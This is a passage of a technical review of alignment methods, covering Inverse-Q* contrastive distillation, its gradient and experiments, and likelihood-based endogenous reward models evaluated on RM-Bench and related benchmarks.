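$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_w(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\,\pi_l(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_w(a' \mid s)^{\alpha}\,\pi_l(a' \mid s)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

The log-probabilities of the target $\hat\pi$ are $\alpha$ times the stronger model's plus $1-\alpha$ times the weaker model's, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast and is unrelated to the temperature in earlier sections. The target equals the weaker model at $\alpha = 0$ and the stronger model at $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the target amplifies the stronger model's differences from the weaker one.

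Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.6 under the stronger model and 0.3 under the weaker one. With $\alpha = 1.4$, its unnormalised weight is $0.6^{1.4} \times 0.3^{-0.4} = 0.792$. The second token's weight is $0.4^{1.4} \times 0.7^{-0.4} = 0.320$. The weights sum to 1.111, so the target probability of the first token is $0.792/1.111$, or about 0.71.

The effect is much larger for tokens whose probabilities under the two models differ by a large factor. A token with a probability of 1% under the stronger model and 0.01% under the weaker one gets a weight of 6.3% at $\alpha = 1.4$ and 10% at $\alpha = 1.5$, before normalisation. The large ratio may be justified, but it may also reflect errors in estimating small probabilities. *REOPD* (2026), which studies the same kind of extrapolation, warns that a single multiplier for all tokens can amplify these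 extremes and must be retuned for each training setting. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) limits the problem by clipping the difference between the two log-probabilities.

### The loss and its gradient

In each round of training, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ writes responses to a batch of prompts. The two contrast models stay frozen and supply the target probability of every token in those responses. Training then reduces the squared log-ratio

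$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left(\log \frac{\hat\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}\right)^2.$$

Inverse-Q* uses no reward model or value model. If the contrast comes from two prompts to the same model, training requires only two models in memory, the policy and one frozen model, compared with four for PPO.

Training treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the gradient for one token is $2\log(\pi_\theta/\hat\pi)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Averaging over the tokens that the policy could have chosen in state $s$ gives

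$$2\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; 2\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The two sides are equal because differentiating the KL divergence produces only one extra term, $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The expected gradient of the squared loss is therefore twice the gradient of the per-token reverse KL divergence. This divergence is called "reverse" because it is averaged over the student's own tokens.

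The two-token example confirms this. If the policy starts as the weaker model, the first token has probability 0.3 and target probability 0.71. The gradient with respect to that token's logit is −1.21 when the policy samples the first token and −0.53 when it samples the second, so gradient descent raises the logit in both cases. The average, weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, is −0.74, which is twice the KL divergence's gradient of −0.37.

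*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result for half the squared log-ratio, an estimator of KL divergence called k2. The proof requires samples from the current policy. If training splits the 500 samples of an Inverse-Q* epoch over several updates, the later updates use text from a slightly older policy, so the equality is only approximate. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) uses the log-ratio directly as a reward instead of squaring it in a loss, which gives the same expected direction.

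### Why it is closer to distillation than to IQ-Learn

Inverse-Q* assumes a better policy at the start and uses that policy's log-ratios to train another one. Xia and colleagues call this "inverse" because it reverses the order of DPO, which first learns a policy from preference labels, after which the policy's log-ratios can score tokens. Unlike IQ-Learn, Inverse-Q* has no expert data, does not use the inverse soft Bellman operator and never computes a soft value.

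On-policy distillation also minimises the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher on text that the student writes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that it is equivalent to RLHF's KL-penalised objective with the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, where $\pi_w$ is the teacher, $\pi_l$ is the reference model and the reward and the penalty have equal weight. They then multiplied the reward by a factor $\lambda$. For each token, their update has the coefficient

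$$\log \pi_\theta - \lambda \log \pi_w - (1-\lambda)\log \pi_l.$$

When $\lambda = \alpha$, this differs from the log-ratio in Inverse-Q* only by the log of the normalising constant. That constant depends on the text so far but not on the next token, so it doesn't change the expected gradient. Inverse-Q* and the 2026 method therefore make the same average update, up to a factor of two.

PPO counts a token's effect on everything that follows and Inverse-Q* does not, so Xia and colleagues' claim that the two optimise the same objective is true only in a limited sense. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the gradient of the KL divergence between complete responses, in which the log-ratio of the whole response multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. Inverse-Q* multiplies each token's gradient by that token's log-ratio alone.

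At $\alpha = 1$, a student that can match the teacher exactly reaches the same optimum either way, but above 1 the two optima differ. The best policy for complete responses also multiplies each token's weight by $\exp(V(s'))$, where $V(s')$ is the soft value, under the scaled reward, of the state the token leads to. In the worked example, if the choice between the two tokens ends the response, the soft value just before that choice is $\log 1.111 = 0.106$. An earlier token that leads to this choice should therefore have 11% more weight than Inverse-Q* gives it. The soft value is larger where the two models disagree more, so the full objective also rewards steering towards points of disagreement. That isn't obviously desirable in an assistant, and leaving it out may do no harm.

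Leaving out later effects also makes training more stable. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which counting all future log-ratios in full led to much larger gradients and a rapid loss of variety in the model's text. An intermediate discount worked better. But the survey also cites a constructed case in which the per-token gradient gives no credit to an early decision that causes disagreement only later.

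Inverse-Q* computes the logits of every token in the vocabulary to normalise its target, but its loss uses only the token that the policy sampled. Song and Zheng explain that a negative signal for a sampled token does not show which token would be better, and that a token the policy almost never samples gets little direct correction. Summing the KL divergence over the full vocabulary would address these problems and remove part of the sampling noise.

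### Context distillation and contrastive decoding

Both halves of Inverse-Q* have predecessors. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022). Those earlier versions trained on a fixed set of text, usually written by the prompted model. If the model being trained writes the text instead, and the prompted model supplies the targets, the result is Inverse-Q* at $\alpha = 1$.

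The extrapolation comes from methods that change how a model generates text without training it. Contrastive decoding, from 2022, favours tokens that a large model rates much higher than a small one does. Classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, exaggerates the effect of a prompt by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. Xia and colleagues cite the 2023 work as the basis for their target. Guidance requires two passes through the model for each token it generates. Inverse-Q* does this extra computation during training, so the trained model needs only one pass per token.

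*RLCD* (2023) had already used contrasting prompts to replace human labels. It generates one response with a prompt that encourages a quality such as harmlessness and another with a prompt that discourages it, then labels the first as preferred. As in standard RLHF, it then trains a reward model on these pairs and optimizes the language model with PPO. Inverse-Q* needs no response pairs because it compares the probabilities directly.

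### Testing the "reward imitation" lemma

Xia and colleagues support their method with a lemma. Suppose policy $\pi_a$ has a higher value than policy $\pi_b$, where value means expected reward plus an entropy bonus. The lemma concerns a mixture of the two, printed as

$$\pi_\theta = (1-\delta)\,\pi_b + \delta\,(\pi_b - \pi_a), \qquad 0 < \delta < 1,$$

and concludes that this mixture is better than $\pi_b$. But the expression is not a probability distribution. The probabilities in $\pi_b - \pi_a$ sum to zero, so the total is $1-\delta$, and some entries can be negative.

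The proof works for the ordinary mixture $(1-\delta)\,\pi_b + \delta\,\pi_a$, which is presumably the intended one. The mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of the two policies' expected rewards. Its entropy is at least the weighted average of their entropies, because entropy is concave. The mixture's value is therefore at least $(1-\delta)V(\pi_b) + \delta V(\pi_a)$, which is higher than $V(\pi_b)$.

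The corrected lemma is true but gives the algorithm little support. It mixes complete responses, as if a coin toss decided which policy would write the whole answer. Mixing token by token can be worse than either policy, for example if one writes in French and the other in English. The lemma also covers only mixtures between the two policies, whereas the experiments use a target beyond the stronger one. Finally, it assumes that $\pi_a$ is better, although finding a better policy is the hard part.

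Even with a teacher that is known to be better, a training step can make the student worse. Song and Zheng cite a proof that this can happen with reverse KL. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question about Australia's capital:

| Answer | Student | Teacher | Student after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 50% | 10% | 46.9% |
| "Sydney" | 49% | 30% | 51.4% |
| "It's Canberra" | 1% | 60% | 1.7% |
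| Total correct | 51% | 70% | 48.6% |

The step moves the student's log-probabilities a tenth of the way to the teacher's and then renormalises. Accuracy falls because the probability of the student's usual correct answer drops faster than the probability of the teacher's most likely wording rises. If training continues until the student matches the teacher, accuracy reaches 70%. A step of the same size toward the ordinary mixture in the corrected lemma would have raised accuracy to 52.9% immediately.

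The paper's second theoretical argument justifies scoring partial responses. It relies on the same identity that Yuan and colleagues used for process rewards. Because this identity holds for any two policies, including two bad ones, it shows that the token scores are consistent with the score of the full response, but not that either measures quality.

### Where human judgement enters

In the main experiments, the stronger policy is the original model with a written principle in its prompt, and the weaker policy is the same model without it. The principle is a few sentences written by a person, which replace thousands of preference comparisons. It tells the model to avoid factual errors, refuse requests that raise security concerns and explain why, keep trying to solve the user's problem if earlier replies haven't, stay on topic, and add background information.

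The principle can only draw out behaviour that the model can already produce. If the model hasn't learned that a product is dangerous for babies, asking it to be careful won't provide that fact. The models in the experiments also learned some of their good assistant behaviour indirectly from preference training. Vicuna, one of the two model families, learned from users' conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. ChatGPT also generated the UltraChat data used to fine-tune Zephyr-7B-SFT.

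The paper doesn't test how much the content of the principle matters, for instance by replacing it with an irrelevant one. A later result suggests such a test is necessary. In Song and Zheng's method, the teacher receives a written list of criteria for each question. Generic lists, and lists randomly reassigned from other questions, also improved the student over its starting point.

Another experiment relies more directly on preference data. Its stronger policy is Zephyr-7B-beta, which was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference labels. Its weaker policy is Zephyr-7B-SFT, the same model before DPO. Inverse-Q* collects no new labels here, but the two models differ only by what DPO learned from the existing ones. Training starts from Zephyr-7B-beta, so at $\alpha = 1$ the student would already equal its target and the loss would be zero. The student therefore changes only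 when the target extrapolates past the DPO model.

### Experiments on Vicuna and Zephyr

The researchers took prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, each with two alternative final responses. They kept the part of each conversation that the alternatives shared and discarded the responses. Each model trained for 15 epochs of 500 samples, or 7,500 in total. The researchers compared Inverse-Q* with PPO, DPO, the original model, and the original model with guiding instructions in its prompt ("prompting"). GPT-4-turbo judged which of two responses was better, with the pair presented in random order. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that Inverse-Q* won and lost, and the rest were ties.

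| Opponent | Zephyr-7B-SFT | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 49.6 / 46.6 | 49.5 / 43.4 | 53.4 / 37.6 |
| DPO | 55.8 / 37.6 | 51.0 / 41.4 | 50.4 / 41.6 |
| Prompting | 53.2 / 38.6 | 52.9 / 41.2 | 51.6 / 42.6 |
| Original model | 57.0 / 37.4 | 61.6 / 29.4 | 60.6 / 32.0 |

Inverse-Q* won more often than it lost in every comparison. It improved greatly on the original models, but its advantage over PPO is less certain. All the percentages for Zephyr and Vicuna-13B are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test prompts. With that many prompts, chance alone can produce a gap of 8 or 9 points between the win and loss rates. Of the comparisons with PPO, only the one on Vicuna-13B shows a gap clearly larger than that.

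In the experiment with the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B-beta, the new model won 58.0% of comparisons against one opponent and lost 41.6%. That opponent is labeled "beta" in the chart but identified as the SFT model in the caption. Against a prompted model, the new model won 54.8% and lost 45.0%.

The researchers also tested the trained models on BeaverTails-Evaluation, a set of harmful requests not used in training that covers 14 categories. They calculated Elo ratings from pairwise comparisons among nine models. The last column gives each Elo gain as the chance that the trained model beats the original model, counting a tie as half a win.

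| Model | Before | After | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-SFT | 794 | 899 | 65% |
| Vicuna-7B | 980 | 1064 | 62% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1055 | 1126 | 60% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 992 | 1037 | 56% |

All four models improved, which is good evidence that training affected responses to more than the HH prompts. Xia and colleagues also point out that the trained Vicuna-7B overtook the original Vicuna-13B and Llama-3-8B, but those models were rated 1055 and 1053, so the trained model's expected score against either is only 51% or 52%. Vicuna-13B improved on every category of harmful request. Vicuna-7B got slightly worse on politics, animal abuse and violence, which the researchers attribute to random variation and its weaker understanding of those topics.

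The evidence for token-level credit is a single example, in which a user asked whether Vick's balm is safe for a baby. The method gave high credit to phrases that carry the advice, such as "do not" and "is not safe for infants". But the scores measure how strongly the principle raises each token's probability, and the researchers did not test whether the scores identify errors.

On a server with eight A800 GPUs, an epoch of training took about seven minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model and eight for a 13-billion-parameter one, so a full run took about two hours. The researchers don't report comparable figures for their PPO and DPO runs.

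### How much does extrapolation add?

The researchers trained the Vicuna models with six values of $\alpha$ and measured the gap between wins and losses against the original model, in percentage points:

| $\alpha$ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 26.2 | 28.4 | 32.2 | 25.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 26.2 | 27.8 | 28.6 |

The first column gives the results without extrapolation, when the method only teaches the model to behave as if the principle were in its prompt. This accounts for 76% of the best result on Vicuna-7B and 62% on Vicuna-13B. Extrapolation probably helps, especially for the larger model, where the gap grows at every step. But the differences between neighbouring values could easily be due to chance.

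The best gaps, 32.2 and 28.6, are also the gaps in the main comparison with the original models. The researchers measured them on the test set, so they appear to have reported results for the values of $\alpha$ that did best on that set. This makes the main results look somewhat better than they would on fresh prompts.

### The judge and the PPO baseline

In the paper, GPT-4 judges which response is more helpful and better follows the user's instructions. Its judging instructions do not mention harm, so the win rates are weak evidence of harmlessness, which is half of what the paper claims to improve, although GPT-4 may still prefer a safe answer to a dangerous request. The principle also includes adding background information, which tends to make answers longer, and language-model judges often favour long answers. GPT-4 is instructed to ignore length, but the paper gives no response lengths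 that would show whether it did.

The comparison with PPO is hard to interpret because the paper does not identify the reward model used for PPO or give its training settings. Xia and colleagues say that PPO depends heavily on tuning, so a poorly tuned version would be easy to beat. The methods also had different goals, since PPO and DPO were trained on preference labels and Inverse-Q* on a principle that may be closer to GPT-4's criteria for a good answer. A fairer comparison would give PPO a reward based on the same principle.

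An algorithm can win with a language-model judge without being better at optimisation. The algorithm in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* only matched PPO on the reward that both were trained to maximise, but consistently beat it when a language model judged the responses.

Xia and colleagues also used a separate reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, to score the two Vicuna models after each epoch. Scores passed the PPO baseline after about two epochs, or 1,000 samples, and levelled off after about six. These scores are useful evidence from a second judge, but they do not establish their claim that Inverse-Q* converges faster than PPO, because the chart shows PPO as a fixed line rather than a training curve.

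The experiments used only English data and models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The models were also modest for their time, and a weak assistant has more to gain from a short set of instructions than one already trained to follow similar principles.

### Evidence from later distillation methods

Experiments in 2026 tested both parts of the method on tasks with correct answers, so they avoided the problems of using a language model as a judge. Ye and colleagues at Microsoft tested the case without extrapolation. They took prompts that an earlier project had optimised for medical questions and trained models to answer without the prompts. The table gives accuracy on 500 held-out questions. "Fixed text" means ordinary context distillation on responses written by the prompted model, and "own text" means distillation on the student's own responses.

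| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled on fixed text | Distilled on own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

Training on the student's own text worked best for all three models. The students also did better without the prompt than their teachers, the original models, did with it, even though the training used no extrapolation. This makes it less surprising that Inverse-Q* beat prompting.

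In another experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote its own prompt by solving mathematics problems and drawing general lessons from its attempts, without seeing the correct answers. It was then trained to behave as if those lessons were in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.7%, compared with 77.6% when the lessons were in the prompt. This method comes closer than Inverse-Q* to learning without further human input, although people still chose the problems and wrote the instructions for extracting lessons.

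Yang and colleagues tested extrapolation by training a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems, then using it as the teacher for its original version. With $\lambda = 1$, the student averaged 46.5% on four sets of competition mathematics, close to the teacher's 46.0%. With $\lambda = 1.25$, it reached 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher to only 46.9%, so longer training alone did not explain the student's advantage. On programming tasks, the student's average rose from 60.8% to 62.1%, against 61.2% for the teacher.

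These gains are small but consistent with the results for $\alpha$ in Inverse-Q*. Raising $\lambda$ further, to 1.5, could make training unstable and reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student exploiting tokens with excessively large log-ratios. Responses also grew longer as $\lambda$ increased.

Other researchers developed the idea behind the Zephyr-7B-beta experiment. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) uses the log-ratio between a DPO-trained teacher and its reference model as a token reward for a smaller student. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) describes Direct-OPD, which takes the difference between a small model before and after reinforcement learning and applies it to a larger one. Both methods use one model's training to benefit another that did not go through it, whereas Zephyr-7B-beta had already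 gone through the training that supplied its signal. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) examines what distillation can add when teacher and student share a starting point and data.

The teacher can also see a demonstration instead of a general principle. Song and Zheng describe SDFT, in which a copy of the model reads an expert's answer and supplies token probabilities for the student's own attempt. In a test on scientific material, models learned new skills better and kept more of their old ones with SDFT than with SFT, except the smallest model, which did worse. Small models may be less able to use a demonstration in the prompt, and a teacher that doesn't benefit from the demonstration can't help the student. Teachers also become less reliable on text they would not have written. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a fixed teacher completes a student's solution less accurately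 as the student's part gets longer.

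## Can a model's own logits serve as a reward model?

A language model's logits can rank responses without any further training. In 2025 this approach roughly matched several trained reward models on one benchmark, mainly because it was good at spotting factual errors in chat answers. Trained reward models have since scored far higher on that benchmark. The basic weakness is that the score reflects how likely the model is to write a response, so a common mistake can score higher than a rarer correct answer.

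### Scoring a response by its likelihood

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li and colleagues apply the inverse soft Bellman operator to the logits $f(s,a)$ of an existing model:

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = f(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $V$ is the soft value computed from the same logits. They call the result the endogenous reward because it comes from within the model. Computing it takes one pass through the model for each response. As before, the intermediate values cancel in the total:

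$$\sum_{t} \hat r(s_t,a_t) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the model's own policy. Since $V(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, ranking two responses means comparing their likelihoods.

Suppose someone asks which planet is the hottest. The answer is Venus, but many people guess Mercury because it is closest to the Sun. A model that learned from their writing might have these probabilities:

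| Response | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Mercury" | 50% | −0.69 |
| "Venus" | 20% | −1.61 |
| "Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat." | 4.3% | −3.15 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the endogenous reward ranks the wrong answer first and the most informative answer last. The long answer scores poorly even though most of its tokens are easy to predict. The model begins with "Venus" 30% of the time, adds a comma in a third of those cases, and then gives each of the next eight tokens a probability of 90%. An extra token can never raise the probability of a response, so the total reward tends to favour short answers.

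### A guarantee about predicted preferences

Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns how well the endogenous reward predicts preferences. It assumes that an expert wrote the training data and that the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal for a true reward $r^*$ plus an entropy bonus. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so a reward $r$ predicts that people will choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $P_r = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. For responses of up to $T$ tokens,

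$$|P_{r^*} - P_{\hat r}| \le \frac{\alpha T}{2}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \max_{s,a}\big|\log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big|.$$

Each response's log-probability under the model differs from its log-probability under the expert by at most $T\varepsilon$, so the reward gap between two responses is wrong by at most $2\alpha T\varepsilon$. The bound then follows because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.

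The guarantee is weak for responses of realistic length. If every token probability is within about 1% of the expert's ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens and guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error below ten percentage points at 500 tokens would require every probability to be within 0.04% of the expert's.

The maximum also covers every token in every possible context, including those far from the training data. The earlier example of a rare token, with a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, makes the bound useless even for a one-token response. Next-token training reduces the average error on text like the training data, not this maximum. Actual predictions may be much more accurate than the bound guarantees, since errors on different tokens can cancel.

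The assumption about the expert is a more basic problem. Suppose the model in the planet example copies its writers perfectly, so $\varepsilon = 0$. The theorem then guarantees perfect predictions of the preferences of a judge who picks "Mercury" over "Venus" 71% of the time. It doesn't guarantee that people have the same preferences when they compare answers.

### How the benchmark scores differ from the theory

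The paper's published scores are not plain log-likelihoods. Li and colleagues give later tokens less weight, using

$$\sum_t \max(\gamma^{\,t-1}, b)\;\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

They argue that earlier tokens influence everything after them. They set $\gamma = 0.93$ and the minimum weight $b = 0.03$ on RM-Bench, their main benchmark, and $\gamma = 0.95$ and $b = 0$ on Multifaceted-Bench. They do not explain how they chose these values.

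The score depends heavily on how a response begins. With the RM-Bench settings, the first 49 tokens of a 300-token response carry about 65% of the weight. With the other settings, the first 14 tokens of a long response carry half the weight and the first 45 carry 90%.

The weights also stop the intermediate values from cancelling. In the earlier two-token example, response AB has probability 19.7% and BA 13.4%. With $\gamma = 0.93$, their weighted rewards are 0.687 and 0.307. Adding 10 to both second-token logits when the first token is A leaves every probability unchanged but lowers AB's weighted reward to −0.013, which puts it below BA. The published scores can therefore depend on constants in the logits that don't affect the model's text. Theorem 1 does not cover this weighted version.

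The scoring model in these tests was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained on preference data. The theory covers models trained only to predict the next token, so it does not strictly apply to these logits. The method needs no new preference comparisons, but the results do not show how well it works on a model that was never trained on any.

The prompt given to this model puts the question and the response under separate headings in the user's message and does not ask for an evaluation. If a benchmark supplies an instruction, such as a description of what a user likes, that instruction goes in the system prompt. RM-Bench supplies none, so its results use Qwen's default system prompt and, unlike the results on the other benchmarks, do not depend on a tailored instruction.

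### Results on RM-Bench

RM-Bench measures how often a reward model scores the correct response above an incorrect one. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that the correct and incorrect responses to each prompt come in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each correct response with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In Easy comparisons the correct response is more elaborate, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate.

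Li and colleagues call their scoring method EndoRM. The table compares its percent accuracy with that of two trained reward models and a model trained with DPO.

| Model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 70.2 | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
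| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 63.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 |

EndoRM had the highest published average, at 70.2 to the Skywork model's 70.1, but the two figures appear to weight the four domains differently. Weighting the domains equally, as the benchmark's official scoring does, gives 71.5 for EndoRM and 70.1 for Skywork. Weighting them by number of prompts gives 70.3 and 72.1. EndoRM's published average is therefore close to its prompt-weighted average, while Skywork's is its equal-weight average. EndoRM beat Skywork only on chat, so which model ranks higher depends on how much weight chat gets.

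Chat is also the smallest domain, with 129 of the 1,327 prompts. Chance could shift a score on so few prompts by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a 13.5-point lead over the next best model in the table. The way the developers built the chat pairs may explain more. According to *RM-Bench* (2024), GPT-4o wrote the correct responses, and the researchers then used a jailbreak prompt to insert factual errors into them. A wrong name or date in otherwise fluent text is often an unlikely token, so a likelihood score can detect it. A mistake that models tend to make on their own would be harder to detect, because they assign it a high probability.

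EndoRM did little better than guessing in maths and code, as did the trained models in the table. Its low score on Hard comparisons is more surprising. The correct response in those comparisons is the shorter one, which plain log-probability should tend to favour, yet EndoRM was right only 49.4% of the time, against 86.9% on Easy ones. The discount and the leftover values probably changed its rankings a great deal. Scores without the discount would help to check this, but Li and colleagues don't report any.

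### Changing the instruction

The endogenous reward can change with the system prompt, because the prompt changes which responses are likely, whereas an ordinary reward model applies the same standard to everyone unless its developers retrain it. Li and colleagues tested this on Multifaceted-Bench, which covers many different user preferences. EndoRM picked the preferred response 59.3% of the time, against 56.9% when the same Qwen model compared the two responses directly. On the UltraFeedback portion, the two methods were nearly equal, at 55.0% and 54.7%. The comparison included no trained reward models.

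A second test used four professional domains, each with its own preferences and system prompt. Each row shows the results for one system prompt, and the columns give its accuracy on each domain's preferences.

| Prompt | Academy | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 76.9% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Business | 65.1% | 69.2% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Literature and art | 32.0% | 32.9% | 63.0% | 36.1% |
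| Entertainment | 30.4% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 72.1% |

Each prompt worked best in its own domain, and a mismatched prompt often reversed the preference. With the entertainment prompt, for example, the model chose the response preferred in academia only 30% of the time. This is good evidence that an instruction can steer the reward, but it also means accuracy depends heavily on choosing the right one. The prompts came from the paper that introduced the dataset. If they were also used to generate the preferred responses, the test partly measures whether a model can recognise text written under the same prompt.

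### Asking the model for a verdict

A generative verifier uses the same logits to score a response by the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is a good answer to a question. This can be seen as a special case of the endogenous reward in which the whole evaluation request is the prompt and "Yes" is a one-token response. The reward for that token is $\alpha \log \hat\pi(\text{Yes} \mid \text{request})$ plus the value at the request. Comparing two responses now involves two different requests, so the values no longer cancel. A verifier avoids this problem by using only the probability.

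The probability a model gives an answer can differ from the probability it gives "Yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. A model might wrongly name Mercury as the hottest planet half the time, yet give "Yes" a low probability when asked whether Mercury is the hottest planet. Using the model as a verifier can therefore correct its common mistakes, if it recognises errors better than it avoids them.

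Li and colleagues compared both methods using the same Qwen model. The verifier averaged 64.6% on RM-Bench, below EndoRM's 70.2%. It was slightly better than EndoRM in maths (58.5%) and clearly better on Hard comparisons (57.8%), but much worse in chat (60.1%). Its accuracy in code was 36.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because tied scores counted as errors. When the researchers instead asked for a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which makes ties more likely, accuracy in code fell to 15.5%.

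The verifier was instructed to answer with only "YES" or "NO", so it could not work through a problem first. The comparison therefore shows only that EndoRM can beat a 7-billion-parameter model that answers without reasoning.

### Trained reward models and judges in 2026

The trained reward models that EndoRM matched in 2025 are no longer the best. *Patterning in Practice* lists RM-Bench results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer series trained on tens of millions of preference pairs. The best model in the series has 8 billion parameters and averages 96.0%, with 93.5% on Hard comparisons. The version with 0.6 billion parameters averages 74.4%, which is higher than EndoRM's score with a model more than ten times as large.

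Language models used as judges have improved too. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 73.1% for GPT-4o and 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. *Skill-RM* (2026) introduces a structured procedure for judging responses and reports 91.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. It also lists 83.9% for RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before it decides.

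These systems differ in size, age and training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to preference labels alone. Li and colleagues tested EndoRM on RM-Bench with only one model, and a newer model's logits might score higher. But the 2025 result no longer supports their claim that endogenous rewards can make a separate reward model obsolete.

### Meaning and wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a related weakness in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and on the same preference data. One kind computed its score with an added output layer. The other used the log-ratio between the trained model and its reference model, as DPO does.

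The log-ratio models were less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models' reliance on particular tokens. Training that raises the log-ratio of one response may leave the log-ratio of another response with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it.

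This evidence is indirect, because the endogenous reward involves no preference training or reference model. But that reward is also based on the probability of an exact string of tokens. In the planet example, it gives two correct answers very different scores because one is worded more fully.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether log-ratio models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers in order to recognise them. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but could not generate a single correct one, so this explanation fails. This is possible because a very unlikely response can still have a high log-ratio if the reference model assigns it an even lower probability.

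The endogenous reward has no reference model, so it lacks this advantage. Its undiscounted total is highest for the model's most likely response, so if that response is wrong, the reward cannot rank every correct response above every incorrect one. It can still help choose among a few samples, as Llama's log-probabilities did in the mathematics test described earlier, even though SFT likelihoods showed almost no correlation with quality across different prompts.

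### Adding verified answers: LC-ERD

*LC-ERD* builds on the endogenous reward but criticises it for favouring likely text over sound reasoning. For each problem, the method samples 64 solutions and keeps those whose final answers pass a check. It combines the logits from these solutions into a consensus distribution, giving more weight to solutions that the original model finds likely. It then adds a shaping term to the endogenous reward, and the values cancel to leave

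$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a \mid s) + \beta\,\big[D(s) - \gamma D(s')\big],$$

where $D(s)$ is the KL divergence from the policy in training to the consensus in state $s$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. A token earns extra reward if it leads to a state where the policy agrees more closely with the consensus. A separate loss pulls the policy's logits directly towards the consensus logits.

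This method uses no preference data, but the check on final answers adds information, and in the paper that check may use known correct answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on a hard part of BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions.

| Method | MATH | MATH Level 5 | BBH | Logic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
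| Original model | 46.2% | 38.5% | 64.2% | 48.1 |
| STaR | 52.1% | 43.8% | 70.4% | 59.6 |
| EndoRM | 53.9% | 44.1% | 71.5% | 62.4 |
| Generative verifier | 56.8% | 45.2% | 72.6% | 61.8 |
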